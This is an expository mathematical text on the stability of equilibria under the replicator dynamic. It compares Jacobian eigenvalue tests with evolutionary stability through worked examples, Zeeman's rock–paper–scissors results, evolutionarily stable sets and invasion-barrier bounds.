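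The trace has a simple formula. The matrix *QA* sends *p* to zero, so its extra eigenvalue is zero and its trace is the sum of the tangent eigenvalues:

$$\text{trace}=\sum_i p_ia_{ii}-v .$$

This is what the members of the population would earn on average if each met only its own type, minus what they actually earn. In the example it equals

$$\frac{2(17-2\alpha)+11\alpha+3(8+\alpha)-(85+\alpha)}{36-\alpha}=\frac{9(\alpha-3)}{36-\alpha}.$$

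The determinant of $\hat QD$ is the determinant of $\hat Q$, which is the product of all three shares, times the determinant of *D*, which is 36 − α. So

$$\text{determinant}=p_1p_2p_3\,(36-\alpha)=\frac{11(17-2\alpha)(8+\alpha)}{(36-\alpha)^2}.$$

The determinant is positive wherever the interior equilibrium exists, so its stability depends only on the sign of the trace. The equilibrium attracts nearby states for −8 < α < 3 and is unstable for 3 < α < 8.5.

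| α | Trace | Determinant | Tangent eigenvalues | Time for one turn | Distance after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1.93 | 0.36 | −0.21 and −1.72 | no turns | – |
| −1 | −0.97 | 1.07 | −0.49 ± 0.91*i* | 6.9 | 3.5% |
| 2 | −0.26 | 1.24 | −0.13 ± 1.10*i* | 5.7 | 47% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.22 | ±1.11*i* | 5.7 | 100% |
| 3.5 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.07 ± 1.09*i* | 5.8 | 149% |

The last two columns follow from the linear equation. With eigenvalues $a\pm ib$, every entry of the displacement is a combination of $e^{at}\cos bt$ and $e^{at}\sin bt$. After time $2\pi/b$ the displacement points in its original direction again, and its length has changed by the factor $e^{2\pi a/b}$. The population therefore spirals in if $a$ is negative and out if $a$ is positive. At α = 3 the linear equation has closed orbits, and we can't tell from them what the full equation does.

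The rotation comes from the game's cycle of best replies. For α below about −4.2 the eigenvalues are real, so the equilibrium is a node and small displacements die out without spiralling.

The eigenvalue with the real part closest to zero sets the long-run speed of return. At α = −1 a small displacement halves about every 1.4 units of time, and at α = 2 about every 5.2. Lowering α further doesn't always speed up the return. At α = −6 one eigenvalue is −1.72 but the other is only −0.21, so after a fast initial adjustment, the remaining displacement halves every 3.3 units. Strategy 3 has a share of less than 5 percent at that equilibrium, and small shares adjust slowly.

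The rate describes the long run, and the distance may grow first. Sandholm's bound is

$$|z(t)|\le Ce^{-\rho t}|z(0)|$$

for the linear equation, where ρ can be any positive number smaller than every |Re λ|. The constant *C* is at least 1 and depends on ρ. At α = 2, take a population with slightly too many users of strategy 2 and correspondingly too few of strategy 3, so that *z* is proportional to (0, 1, −1). Its straight-line distance from equilibrium initially grows at a relative rate of 0.185, although both eigenvalues have negative real parts. The spiral is elongated, and this displacement starts on a stretch that leads outwards.

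A shortcut in Carvalho's lecture slides, *Local Stability*, which checks the sign of $z'Jz$, doesn't help here for the same reason. If $z'Jz$ is negative for every nonzero tangent vector $z$, all tangent eigenvalues have negative real parts, and if it is positive for every such $z$, nearby states move away. At α = 2 it is positive for (0, 1, −1) and negative for (1, 0, −1), so neither condition holds and one has to compute the eigenvalues.

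Linearisation also preserves the shape of the trajectories in this example, so the spirals at α = −1, 2 and 3.5 are spirals of the replicator equation too. Sandholm notes that the Hartman–Grobman theorem, the usual justification for linearising, only matches trajectories by a continuous deformation, which can turn a spiral into a node. A smooth matching keeps a spiral a spiral, and one exists if the equation is smooth enough and the eigenvalues are distinct and meet a mild extra condition. A complex pair with a nonzero real part always meets that condition.

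### Checklist

1. Check that *p* is a rest point. All strategies in use must earn the same payoff *v*.
2. For each unused strategy, compute its payoff against *p* minus *v*. If any of these differences is positive, *p* is unstable and the test is over.
3. Keep only the strategies in use and find the internal eigenvalues.
   - With one strategy there are none.
   - With two, the only one is $p_1p_2(a_{11}-a_{12}-a_{21}+a_{22})$.
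   - With three, compute the trace, $\sum_i p_ia_{ii}-v$, and the determinant, $p_1p_2p_3\det D$.
   - With more, compute the eigenvalues of $\hat QD$ numerically.
4. If a program returns the eigenvalues of the full *n* × *n* Jacobian, check that each column sums to −*v*, then remove the eigenvalue −*v* once. In case of doubt, add a constant to every payoff and run the program again. Only the spurious eigenvalue moves.
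5. If every remaining eigenvalue has a negative real part, *p* attracts nearby states, and the real part closest to zero gives the long-run rate of return. If any real part is positive, *p* is unstable. If the largest is zero, use another method, such as a Lyapunov function.

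## Where the Jacobian test and evolutionary stability disagree

Every regular ESS passes the Jacobian test, but an equilibrium can pass the test without being an ESS. Any such equilibrium uses at least three strategies. At a pure state, the Jacobian test and the definition of a regular ESS both require every other strategy to earn strictly less. At a mixture of two strategies, the only internal eigenvalue is $p_1p_2$ times $z'Az$ for $z=(1,-1)$, so the two conditions agree there too. With three or more strategies, $z'Az$ can be positive for some direction $z$ even when every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

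### A group that earns more and still disappears

This happens in the worked example whenever α is between 0 and 3. Taylor and Jonker explained why by following a group of deviants at α = 1. The same explanation works at α = 2, where the equilibrium is *p* = (13, 11, 10)/34. Suppose a tenth of the population switches to the mixture *q* = (9, 8, 0)/17, so that nine members of the group use strategy 1 for every eight that use strategy 2.

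| Strategy | Share in *p* | Share in *q* | Share after the switch | Payoff | Growth rate of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.529 | 0.397 | 2.456 | −0.093 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.471 | 0.338 | 2.662 | +0.113 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.265 | 2.544 | −0.005 |

The group earns 2.553 on average and the residents earn 2.548, so *p* is not an ESS. But the group's two kinds of members do very differently. Those who use strategy 2 earn 0.2 more than those who use strategy 1, so the group's composition changes at once, and the population moves towards strategy 2 instead of towards *q*. As it moves, the payoffs change, and the population starts to circle the equilibrium. The linear approximation gives the following displacements from *p* over one turn, in percentage points:

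| Time | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −2.9 |
| 1.4 | −2.5 | +2.9 | −0.4 |
| 2.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| 4.3 | +1.7 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| 5.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −1.4 |

After one turn the population is back on the line between *p* and *q*, at less than half its original distance from *p*.

The group would benefit from its higher average only if it kept its ratio of nine to eight. Each member who uses strategy 2 would have to give up 0.109, which would raise the others by 0.097 and leave every member with 2.553. An ESS is safe both when individuals reproduce independently and when a group acts together. Taylor and Jonker conclude that an equilibrium like this one is stable when individuals reproduce independently but remains vulnerable to a group that acts together.

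### A second attractor

An interior ESS attracts every interior state, so no other state can be an attractor. An interior equilibrium that merely passes the Jacobian test has no such guarantee, as Zeeman showed with the game

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&6&-4\\-3&0&5\\-1&3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the payoff matrix sums to 2, so all three strategies earn 2/3 at the even mixture. On the tangent space, the Jacobian has trace −2/3 and determinant 1/3, so its eigenvalues are $-\tfrac13\pm i\tfrac{\sqrt2}{3}$. Their real parts are negative, so the even mixture attracts nearby states. It is not an ESS, because strategy 1 earns as much as the mixture does against the mixture (2/3) and more than the mixture does against strategy 1 (0 versus −4/3).

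A population in which everybody uses strategy 1 is also an attractor. Residents earn 0 there, while newcomers earn −3 with strategy 2 and −1 with strategy 3, so strategy 1 is a strict Nash equilibrium and a regular ESS. The curve separating the two basins of attraction ends at (4/5, 0, 1/5), a saddle on the edge between strategies 1 and 3. A population of strategies 1 and 3 with only a trace of strategy 2 ends up with strategy 1 alone when strategy 1 starts above about 80 percent. Below that, strategy 3 becomes more common, strategy 2 then spreads among the users of strategy 3, and the population spirals into the even mixture.

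Zeeman also reads the game as a model of three chemicals that help or hinder one another's production. The order in which they are added determines whether all three persist as a mixture or only one remains.

### Stability when individuals can mix

In Zeeman's game the successful invader is a pure strategy, so here the invading group has no composition that could shift. The residents' composition shifts instead. If every resident really played the even mixture, and a share *y* of the population played strategy 1, the invaders' lead would be $\tfrac43y$ and their share would follow

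$$\dot y=\tfrac43\,y^2(1-y).$$

The invaders would slowly take over. When the residents are instead equal numbers of three pure types, the same invasion fails.

A theorem by Cressman makes this dependence on the types exact. In the version that Hofbauer and Sigmund give, each type *k* in the population plays a fixed strategy $y^k$, which may be mixed, and makes up a share $s_k$. The population's average strategy is $x=\sum_k s_ky^k$, and the shares follow the replicator equation for the types:

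$$\dot s_k=s_k\,(y^k-x)'Ax .$$

A strategy *p* is *strongly stable* if, for every finite set of types that can be combined to give *p*, the average strategy converges to *p* whenever it starts close enough. How close may depend on the set. By Cressman's theorem, a strategy is an ESS if and only if it is strongly stable.

One direction is immediate. If the only types are *p* and some other strategy *q*, strong stability requires a small group of *q*-players to die out, which is the invasion definition of an ESS. The other direction is easy to prove when *p* uses every strategy. Choose weights $c_k$, adding up to one, with $\sum_k c_ky^k=p$. As long as all the types with positive weights are present,

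$$\frac{d}{dt}\sum_k c_k\log s_k=\sum_k c_k\,(y^k-x)'Ax=p'Ax-x'Ax ,$$

which is positive unless *x* = *p*. This is the relative-entropy argument again, with types in place of pure strategies.

The ordinary replicator dynamic has only the pure strategies as types, so the Jacobian test checks just that set, while the ESS conditions cover every possible set of types. At α = 2 in the worked example, a population of *p*-players and *q*-players does not return to *p*. If *y* is the share of *q*-players, $\dot y\approx0.043\,y^2(1-y)$, so the *q*-players take over, but they take about 1,170 units of time to grow from 1 percent to 2 percent. With only pure types, a small displacement halves in about 5 units. So *p* is not evolutionarily stable, but the *q*-players spread so slowly that other changes in the population could easily matter more.

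For models without mixed types or transfers, Taylor and Jonker regarded the eigenvalue condition as the right notion of stability. They still expected biologists to keep using the ESS, partly because its definition needs no assumption about how payoff turns into growth.

### When the two notions coincide

Taylor and Jonker also pointed out that many games in the literature had only two strategies, in which case it doesn't matter which notion one uses. With two strategies,

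$$p'Ax-x'Ax=(p_1-x_1)\big[(Ax)_1-(Ax)_2\big],\qquad \dot x_1=x_1(1-x_1)\big[(Ax)_1-(Ax)_2\big].$$

A *p*-player beats the average exactly when the share of strategy 1 is moving towards $p_1$. So local superiority, which defines an ESS, is equivalent to convergence from all nearby states.

The notions also coincide when *A* is symmetric or can be made symmetric by adding constants to its columns. At an interior equilibrium, step 3 in the proof of Hines's lemma gives $\bar u'Au=\lambda\,\bar y'Qy$ for an eigenvector *u* = *Qy*. If *A* is symmetric, both products are real, so every eigenvalue is real and the population cannot circle. The eigenvalues are then all negative exactly when $z'Az<0$ for every nonzero tangent vector *z*.

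Outside these cases, disagreement can be common. Nassor and colleagues generated 10,000 random games with ten strategies for each setting and classified the equilibria on all 1,023 supports. One family of games describes strains of an infection, where μ is the ratio of single infections to infections with two strains. Most of the stable states were ESSs when μ was small, but more than 80 percent were not when μ was large.

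The formula for the payoffs explains the trend. With random numbers $c_{ij}$, strategy *i* earns

$$a_{ij}=c_{ji}-c_{jj}+\mu\,(c_{ji}-c_{ij})$$

against strategy *j*. For a tangent vector *z*, the second term contributes nothing to $z'Az$ because it is a column constant, and the terms with μ cancel in pairs. So $z'Az$ doesn't depend on μ at all. What changes is which strategies coexist. As μ grows, the stable states use more strategies on average, and a random quadratic form is rarely negative in every direction when there are many directions. The ESSs that remain are small. At μ = 10 most of the games had no stable state of any kind.

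### A limit cycle that does not exist

At α = 3 in the worked example, the tangent eigenvalues are ±1.11*i*, so the Jacobian test is inconclusive.

Taylor and Jonker argued that a stable limit cycle exists when α is slightly above 3. Their reasoning is valid, but it starts from the false premise that higher-order terms make the equilibrium attract at α = 3. If the equilibrium did attract there, the flow would cross some small loop around it inwards, and would still do so for slightly larger α. The equilibrium repels at those larger values, so trajectories would be trapped in a ring that contains no rest point. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for systems in the plane, a trajectory trapped in this way must approach a closed orbit, which would be a stable limit cycle.

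Zeeman proved this by treating the game as a form of rock–paper–scissors. Subtracting 2, α and 3 from the three columns leaves the dynamic unchanged and gives

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1-\alpha&2\\3&0&-3\\-1&4-\alpha&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For α between 1 and 4, strategy 1 beats strategy 3, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 and strategy 2 beats strategy 1. Zeeman's theorem covers all games with this pattern of signs. They have one interior equilibrium, and what happens depends on the determinant:

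- if det *B* > 0, the equilibrium attracts every interior state;
- if det *B* = 0, every other interior trajectory is a closed orbit around it;
- if det *B* < 0, every other interior trajectory approaches the boundary.

The determinant is the product of the three winners' payoffs minus the product of the three losses. Here it is 6(4 − α) − 3(α − 1) = 9(3 − α), which is zero at α = 3.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function that differs from relative entropy. Zeeman first changes coordinates to move the equilibrium to the centre of the triangle, but one can also write his function in the original coordinates. Let $u_i=x_i/p_i$ be the ratio of each share to its equilibrium value. Take positive weights $b_1,b_2,b_3$ that sum to one and are proportional to 1/(5 + 13α), 1/(75 − 3α) and 1/(61 − 13α). Then

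$$V(x)=\frac{b_1u_1+b_2u_2+b_3u_3}{u_1^{b_1}u_2^{b_2}u_3^{b_3}}$$

is a weighted arithmetic mean divided by the geometric mean with the same weights. It is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when all the ratios are equal, which means *x* = *p*. Differentiating along a trajectory gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log V=-\frac{9(3-\alpha)}{2(36-\alpha)}\cdot\frac{\sum_i b_iu_i^2-M^2}{M},\qquad M=\sum_i b_iu_i .$$

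The numerator of the last fraction is the variance of the ratios, so it is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. *V* therefore always falls if α < 3 and always rises if α > 3, and neither case leaves room for a closed orbit. At α = 3 it is constant. The equilibrium is then the even mixture, the weights are 3/11, 2/11 and 6/11, and every trajectory keeps the value of

$$\frac{x_1^3\,x_2^2\,x_3^6}{(3x_1+2x_2+6x_3)^{11}}$$

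that it started with. The level curves of this function are closed loops, and all the cycles of the game occur at this one value of α.

The calculation requires only positive weights, so it also covers α from 0 to 1, where the signs no longer follow the rock–paper–scissors pattern. For negative α, the interior equilibrium is an ESS. Together, these results show that the equilibrium attracts every interior state for all α between −8 and 3, although the game has no ESS for α from 0 to 3.

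When α is between 3 and 4, the population passes near one corner after another and stays longer each time. The entries of *B* give the rates at which rare strategies grow and shrink near each corner. One example is α = 3.5 with a population almost entirely of strategy 1 and strategy 2 at a frequency of one in a million.

1. Strategy 2 grows at a rate of 3 and takes over after about 4.6 units of time. Meanwhile strategy 3 shrinks at a rate of 1, to about 1 percent.
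2. Strategy 3 grows at a rate of 0.5 and takes over after another 9.2 units. Strategy 1 shrinks at a rate of 2.5, to about $10^{-10}$.
3. Strategy 1 grows at a rate of 2 and takes over after another 11.5 units, by which time strategy 2 is down to about $10^{-15}$.

Each later lap takes 2.5 times as long as the one before it. This factor is the product of the losses divided by the product of the winnings, 7.5/3. In a real population, a strategy with a share of $10^{-15}$ is extinct, and without strategy 2 the cycle would stop at strategy 1.

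Zeeman could not rule out limit cycles in every three-strategy game, because his proof was incomplete for four of his other classes. Hofbauer settled the question in 1981. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the replicator dynamic with three strategies never has an isolated closed orbit, so it has no limit cycles.

A zero real part need not produce closed orbits when there are more strategies. In the hypercycle with four types, let each type earn 1 against the next type in the circle and 0 otherwise. The tangent eigenvalues at the even mixture are −1/4 and ±*i*/4. The product of the four shares changes at the relative rate

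$$1-4(x_1+x_3)(x_2+x_4)=\big[(x_1+x_3)-(x_2+x_4)\big]^2 ,$$

which is never negative. It is zero whenever types 1 and 3 together make up half the population, but Zeeman shows that trajectories cross this set without staying in it, so the product keeps rising and the population converges to the even mixture.

Adding a payoff ε against the type two places ahead changes the complex eigenvalues to (−ε ± *i*)/4. For 0 < ε < 1 the equilibrium is an ESS. When ε is slightly below zero, the equilibrium is unstable and a small closed orbit around it attracts nearby trajectories. Taylor and Jonker expected to find this kind of limit cycle with three strategies.

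### An ESS with a zero eigenvalue

The Jacobian test can also be inconclusive at an ESS, if the ESS is not regular. Sandholm gives a two-strategy example in which strategy 1 always earns 1 and strategy 2 earns $x_1-\varepsilon$. At ε = 0 the payoff matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting 1 from both columns gives the earlier example of an ESS to which the population returns ever more slowly. For any ε ≥ 0 the share *y* of strategy 2 follows

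$$\dot y=-y(1-y)(y+\varepsilon),$$

and the tangent eigenvalue at *y* = 0 is −ε. With ε = 0, *y* shrinks only like 1/*t*. Even a modest disadvantage against strategy 1 changes the long-run behaviour completely. The exact solution gives these times:

| Share of strategy 2 falls | Time if ε = 0 | Time if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| from 10% to 1% | 92 | 18 |
| from 1% to 0.1% | 902 | 22 |
| from 0.1% to 0.01% | 9,002 | 23 |

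The zero eigenvalue alone is not evidence of stability. If strategy 2 earned 2 against itself instead of 0, the eigenvalue at strategy 1 would still be zero, but the equation would be $\dot y=y^2(1-y)$ and strategy 2 would take over. The second ESS condition distinguishes the two games because it compares the strategies' payoffs against strategy 2.

A non-regular ESS is also sensitive to small errors in the payoffs. If strategy 2 earns a small amount δ more against both strategies, so that it earns 1 + δ against strategy 1, then strategy 1 is no longer an equilibrium. The population instead settles where strategy 2 has a share of δ. Zeeman calls this an exchange of stabilities, because a mixed equilibrium moves away from the corner and replaces it as the attractor. In this game the effect is small, since an error of 0.01 in the payoffs leaves strategy 2 with only 1 percent of the population.

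In the worked example at α = −8, the mixture (3/4, 1/4, 0) is a non-regular ESS. Its internal eigenvalue is −2.25 and its transversal eigenvalue is zero. The shares of strategies 1 and 2 quickly adjust until both earn the same payoff. Strategy 3, whose share is *y*, then earns $\tfrac{11}{3}y$ less than they do, so $\dot y\approx-\tfrac{11}{3}y^2$. Its share takes about 27 units of time to fall from 1 percent to half a percent, and twice as long to halve again.

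### Games without an ESS

As the worked example shows for α between 0 and 4, the lack of an ESS says little about what the population will do.

When a population follows a closed orbit in the interior, its average state over one lap is the interior equilibrium. Each $\log x_i$ returns to its initial value after a lap, so the payoff to each strategy, averaged over the lap, equals the average of $x'Ax$. Payoffs are linear in the shares, so all the strategies earn the same against the average state, and that state is an equilibrium. At α = 3, each strategy's share therefore averages exactly one third on every closed orbit. Zeeman uses the same argument to show that a game without an interior rest point has no interior closed orbit.

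Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a weaker guarantee than convergence, which they call *permanence*. A game is permanent if all interior trajectories eventually enter, and stay in, some region that keeps a fixed distance from the boundary, so that no strategy dies out. It is enough to find one interior state *p* with

$$p'Ab>b'Ab\quad\text{for every rest point } b \text{ on the boundary.}$$

Here *p* only has to beat the average payoff at the rest points on the boundary, whereas an ESS must beat it in every state near the ESS. For α between 1 and 4, the only such rest points are the three corners, and some *p* satisfies the inequalities exactly when α < 3. At α = 2, for instance, *p* = (2, 1, 2)/5 works. In a permanent game, the time averages along every interior trajectory converge to the interior equilibrium, even if that equilibrium is unstable.

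Hypercycles of any length are permanent, so all the types survive. With five or more types, the equilibrium is unstable, and Sandholm notes that the dynamic has a stable periodic orbit. The types' shares keep oscillating, but they are equal on average over time.

With three strategies the state moves in a triangle. Trajectories in a plane can't cross, so they can only approach rest points, closed orbits or chains of trajectories that link rest points. Four strategies add a third dimension, which removes this restriction. Zeeman wrote in 1980 that he did not know whether strange attractors could occur. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that numerical simulations with four strategies show chaotic attractors. They add that a complete classification seems out of reach, because the ratios $x_i/x_n$ turn a replicator equation with *n* strategies into a Lotka–Volterra equation for *n* − 1 species. Classifying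 the four-strategy games would therefore mean classifying all three-species ecosystems of that type.

A unique equilibrium doesn't prevent this kind of failure. In the Hofbauer–Swinkels game, which Sandholm describes, the payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-1&\varepsilon\\\varepsilon&0&0&-1\\-1&\varepsilon&0&0\\0&-1&\varepsilon&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At ε = 0 the matrix is symmetric, and average payoff is highest on a closed path along four edges of the tetrahedron, where every point is a Nash equilibrium. For small positive ε the only Nash equilibrium is the even mixture. But there is still an attractor near the four edges, so a population that starts with $x_1x_3+x_2x_4$ clearly below 1/8 stays permanently away from the equilibrium.

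### Evolutionarily stable sets

Some games have no ESS merely because several strategies are interchangeable. Add to Hawk–Dove a third strategy, Mixer, that plays Hawk half the time and Dove half the time:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&2&\tfrac12\\0&1&\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac32&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

A population of half Hawks and half Doves is no longer an ESS, because Mixers do exactly as well as the residents against every opponent. A population of all Mixers isn't an ESS either, for the same reason. But any population in which half of all actions are Hawk resists invaders that would change this proportion.

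An *evolutionarily stable set* captures this situation. It is a set *G* of states such that, for every *g* in *G* and every state *x*,

1. $x'Ag\le g'Ag$, so every member of *G* is a Nash equilibrium;
2. if $x'Ag=g'Ag$ and *x* is outside *G*, then $x'Ax<g'Ax$.

An evolutionarily stable set is defined like an ESS, except that members of the set may tie with each other. A set with a single member is evolutionarily stable exactly when that member is an ESS. In the extended Hawk–Dove game, *G* is the line segment from (½, ½, 0) to (0, 0, 1). If a population outside *G* plays Hawk with overall frequency *h*, a member of *G* earns $\tfrac12(1-2h)^2$ more than the population's average payoff.

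Hofbauer and Sigmund state that each member of such a set is Lyapunov stable and the set as a whole is asymptotically stable. If the set contains an interior state, every interior trajectory converges to the set. The population's starting point determines which member it reaches. In this example the Mixers' payoff is always the average of the payoffs to Hawks and Doves, so $x_3^2/(x_1x_2)$ never changes. A population that starts with 10 percent Hawks, 70 percent Doves and 20 percent Mixers ends up with about 36, 36 and 27 percent. At every interior point of the segment, the Jacobian has a zero eigenvalue along the segment, so the Jacobian test cannot detect this kind of stability.

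In the game of Maynard Smith and Price, Retaliator doesn't belong to any evolutionarily stable set. By their figures, Retaliator and Mouse earn the same payoff against each other and against themselves, so by condition 2 any evolutionarily stable set that contains Retaliator must also contain every mixture of the two, including a population of Mice alone. That population is not a Nash equilibrium, because aggressive strategies do better against Mice than Mice do. Standard rock–paper–scissors has no evolutionarily stable set at all, since its only Nash equilibrium, the even mixture, is not an ESS.

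## How large a disturbance the equilibrium withstands

Asymptotic stability guarantees a return only from nearby states, and the neighbourhood may be tiny. An equilibrium can pass every test described so far, yet the population may not return to it after a tenth of its members change strategy. The inequalities from the earlier proofs, with their constants kept, give numerical bounds on the disturbances an equilibrium withstands.

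### Single displacements and invasion barriers

An interior ESS is globally stable, so it recovers from any single displacement that leaves every strategy present. Its invasion barrier against every mutant is 1, as *MA3662 Lecture 16* notes for a game that differs from Hawk–Dove only by constants added to the columns of the payoff matrix.

On the way back, some shares may fall before they rise, which matters in a small population. Because *H* never rises, it limits how far they fall. Merging all strategies except *i* into one can only lower *H*, so

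$$p_i\log\frac{p_i}{x_i}+(1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-x_i}\le H(x)\le H(x(0)).$$

In the earlier calculation at α = −1, which starts at (¼, ¼, ½) with *H* ≈ 0.237, strategy 2 declines at first. Solving the inequality for $x_2$ shows that strategy 2's share never drops below about 7 percent.

An ESS that leaves some strategy unused may attract only part of the simplex. Let *u* be what an invader *q* loses against the residents, $p'Ap-q'Ap$, and let *w* be what it gains against other invaders, $q'Aq-p'Aq$. The residents' lead at invader share ε is $(1-\varepsilon)u-\varepsilon w$. If *w* is positive, the barrier is therefore

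$$\frac{u}{u+w}.$$

In a two-strategy game with positive payoffs *a* and *b* on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, strategy 2 is an ESS. Against it, strategy 1 has *u* = *b* and *w* = *a*, so the barrier is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The tangent eigenvalue at strategy 2 is −*b*.

| Payoffs (*a*, *b*) | Eigenvalue at strategy 2 | Barrier against strategy 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 10) | −10 | 9.1% |
| (1, 2) | −2 | 66.7% |

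In the game with payoffs (100, 10), small disturbances die out five times as fast as in the game with payoffs (1, 2). But if a tenth of the population switches to strategy 1, that strategy takes over in the first game and disappears in the second. The eigenvalue depends only on payoffs against strategy 2, while the barrier also depends on what the invaders earn from each other. Dividing all payoffs by ten divides the eigenvalue by ten but doesn't change the barrier.

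With two strategies, the ESS with the barrier above one half is the one economists call risk dominant. Milchtaich (2017), in *Static Stability in Games*, identifies this equilibrium from players' incentives, without using a dynamic. His condition is that when players switch one by one from the equilibrium strategy to the other, switching lowers their payoffs on average. In the game above, the average payoff change for players leaving strategy 2 is (*a* − *b*)/2, which is negative exactly when *b* > *a*.

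### From barriers to basins

The compactness argument for local superiority also shows that every two-player ESS has a uniform barrier, a positive share β below which every invader does worse than the residents. Weibull (2012) points out in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that the smallest possible mutant share in a population of *N* individuals is 1/*N*, so if the barriers came arbitrarily close to zero, some mutant could start above its barrier however large *N* was. In games with more players, an ESS can lack a uniform barrier, and Blanc and Hansen cite a four-player example by Milchtaich.

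For a pure ESS, the uniform barrier β also gives a region from which the replicator dynamic returns to the equilibrium. If *p* is the pure strategy *k*, then $H=-\log x_k$, so *H* falls exactly when the share of strategy *k* rises. In any state with $x_k>1-\beta$, invaders make up less than β of the population, so *p* earns more than the average payoff and $x_k$ rises to one, whatever mix of strategies the invaders play.

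In the worked example at α = 5, strategy 2 is a pure ESS. Suppose the invaders use strategy 1 with probability *s* and strategy 3 otherwise. Then *u* = 1 + 3*s* and *w* = 3 − 5*s* − *s*², and the barrier is

$$\frac{1+3s}{4-2s-s^2}.$$

The invasion barrier is smallest at *s* = 0, where it equals ¼, so every population with more than 75 percent of strategy 2 returns to the equilibrium.

The true basin is much larger. At α = 5 strategy 2 is the only attractor, and every interior population converges to it except those at the interior equilibrium or on a single curve that ends at (0, ¾, ¼). A large invasion by strategy 3 succeeds at first, but then strategy 1 displaces strategy 3, and strategy 2 displaces strategy 1. In a finite population, strategy 2 might well die out before it recovers.

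The ESS definition tests one mutant strategy at a time. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, count it as an early success of the theory that an ESS also withstands several pure strategies that invade together. They must still be few, and barriers against single pure rivals don't show how few. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\-1&-1&19\\-1&19&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In a population of strategies 1 and 2, strategy 2 always earns exactly 1 less than strategy 1, so it disappears even from a share of 90 percent. The same is true of strategy 3 in a population of strategies 1 and 3. But strategies 2 and 3 earn a lot against each other. If they are equally common and together make up a share *y*, each earns 10*y* − 1 while strategy 1 earns 0, so they take over whenever *y* is above 10 percent. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) gives general conditions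 under which a strategy wins from every state on both of its edges but has only a small basin of attraction around it.

A stricter condition requires the resident strategy to earn more than each of several mutant groups present at once. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) proves that only pure strategies can meet it. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of the payoffs to its pure components, so it can't earn more than every one of them when they appear as mutants. In Hawk–Dove, if residents play each strategy half the time, a few extra Hawks make pure Doves the most successful type.

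### Level sets of *H* at a mixed boundary equilibrium

When an ESS on the boundary mixes several strategies, a disturbance can change their proportions as well as bring in newcomers. The invasion barrier against newcomers does not account for the change in proportions. To cover both effects, we find the region where *p* earns a higher payoff than the population average, and then the largest *h* for which all states with *H* < *h* lie inside that region. The population returns to *p* from every such state because *H* keeps falling.

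Take the normalised Hawk–Dove game and add a third strategy that earns 2 against its own kind and nothing otherwise:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The state *p* = (½, ½, 0) is an ESS, and its barrier against strategy 3 is 0.5/2.5, or 20 percent. In a state *x*, the lead of *p* over the average is

$$\tfrac12\big[x_3(1-5x_3)+(x_1-x_2)^2\big],$$

which is positive whenever $x_3$ is positive and below 0.2, and also when $x_3=0$ unless $x=p$. Here $H=-\log(2\sqrt{x_1x_2})$, and $2\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ is at most $x_1+x_2$. If it exceeds 0.8, then $x_3$ is below 0.2, so the population returns from every state with $2\sqrt{x_1x_2}>0.8$.

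The population (0.425, 0.425, 0.15) satisfies this condition. The population (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) does not, although strategy 3 is below its barrier of 20 percent. Strategies 1 and 2 depend on each other for their payoffs, and strategy 2 is so rare that strategy 1 earns almost nothing. Strategy 3 spreads before strategy 2 can recover and then takes over.

### The constant *c*

For an interior ESS, $\dot H=z'Az$ with $z=x-p$. To turn this into a rate, let *c* be the largest number for which

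$$z'Az\le -c\,|z|^2\quad\text{for every tangent vector } z.$$

The constant *c* is positive exactly when an interior equilibrium is an ESS. *The long-run behavior of the stochastic replicator dynamics* (Imhof, 2005) shows how to compute it. The method averages *A* with its transpose, then subtracts from each entry of the result the means of its row and its column and adds the mean of all entries. The resulting matrix has the eigenvalue 0 for the vector of ones, and the largest of its other eigenvalues is −*c*. Imhof interprets the absolute value of this eigenvalue as a measure of how strongly the ESS attracts the population.

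In Hawk–Dove, $z'Az=-2(h-\tfrac12)^2$ and $|z|^2=2(h-\tfrac12)^2$, so *c* = 1. In rock–paper–scissors with a gain of *w* for a win and a loss of *l*, Hofbauer and Sandholm show that $z'Az$ equals $-\tfrac12(w-l)|z|^2$ in every tangent direction, so *c* = (*w* − *l*)/2. The worked example has

$$c=\frac{3-\alpha-\sqrt{\alpha^2-3\alpha+9}}{3}$$

for negative α. At α = −1 this is about 0.131, and it shrinks to zero as α approaches zero, where the equilibrium stops being an ESS. The number describes only the weakest direction, which at α = −1 is roughly (1.5, 1, −2.5). In the strongest direction $z'Az$ is about −2.54|*z*|², nineteen times as negative.

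### How fast the population returns

To get from *c* to a rate, we need to compare *H* with the distance |*z*|. They satisfy

$$|z|^2\;\le\;H(x)\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{z_i^2}{x_i}.$$

The upper bound follows from $\log t\le t-1$ with $t=p_i/x_i$. The lower bound uses Pinsker's inequality from information theory, $H\ge\tfrac12\big(\sum|z_i|\big)^2$. The entries of a tangent vector sum to zero, so if the positive entries sum to $S$, the negative entries sum to $-S$. Hence $\sum|z_i|=2S$ and $|z|^2\le 2S^2$.

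Now suppose that no share falls below some floor *m* during the return. Then *H* is at most |*z*|²/*m*, so $\dot H\le-c|z|^2\le-cmH$, and

$$H(x(t))\le H(x(0))\,e^{-cmt},\qquad |x(t)-p|\le\sqrt{H(x(0))}\;e^{-cmt/2}.$$

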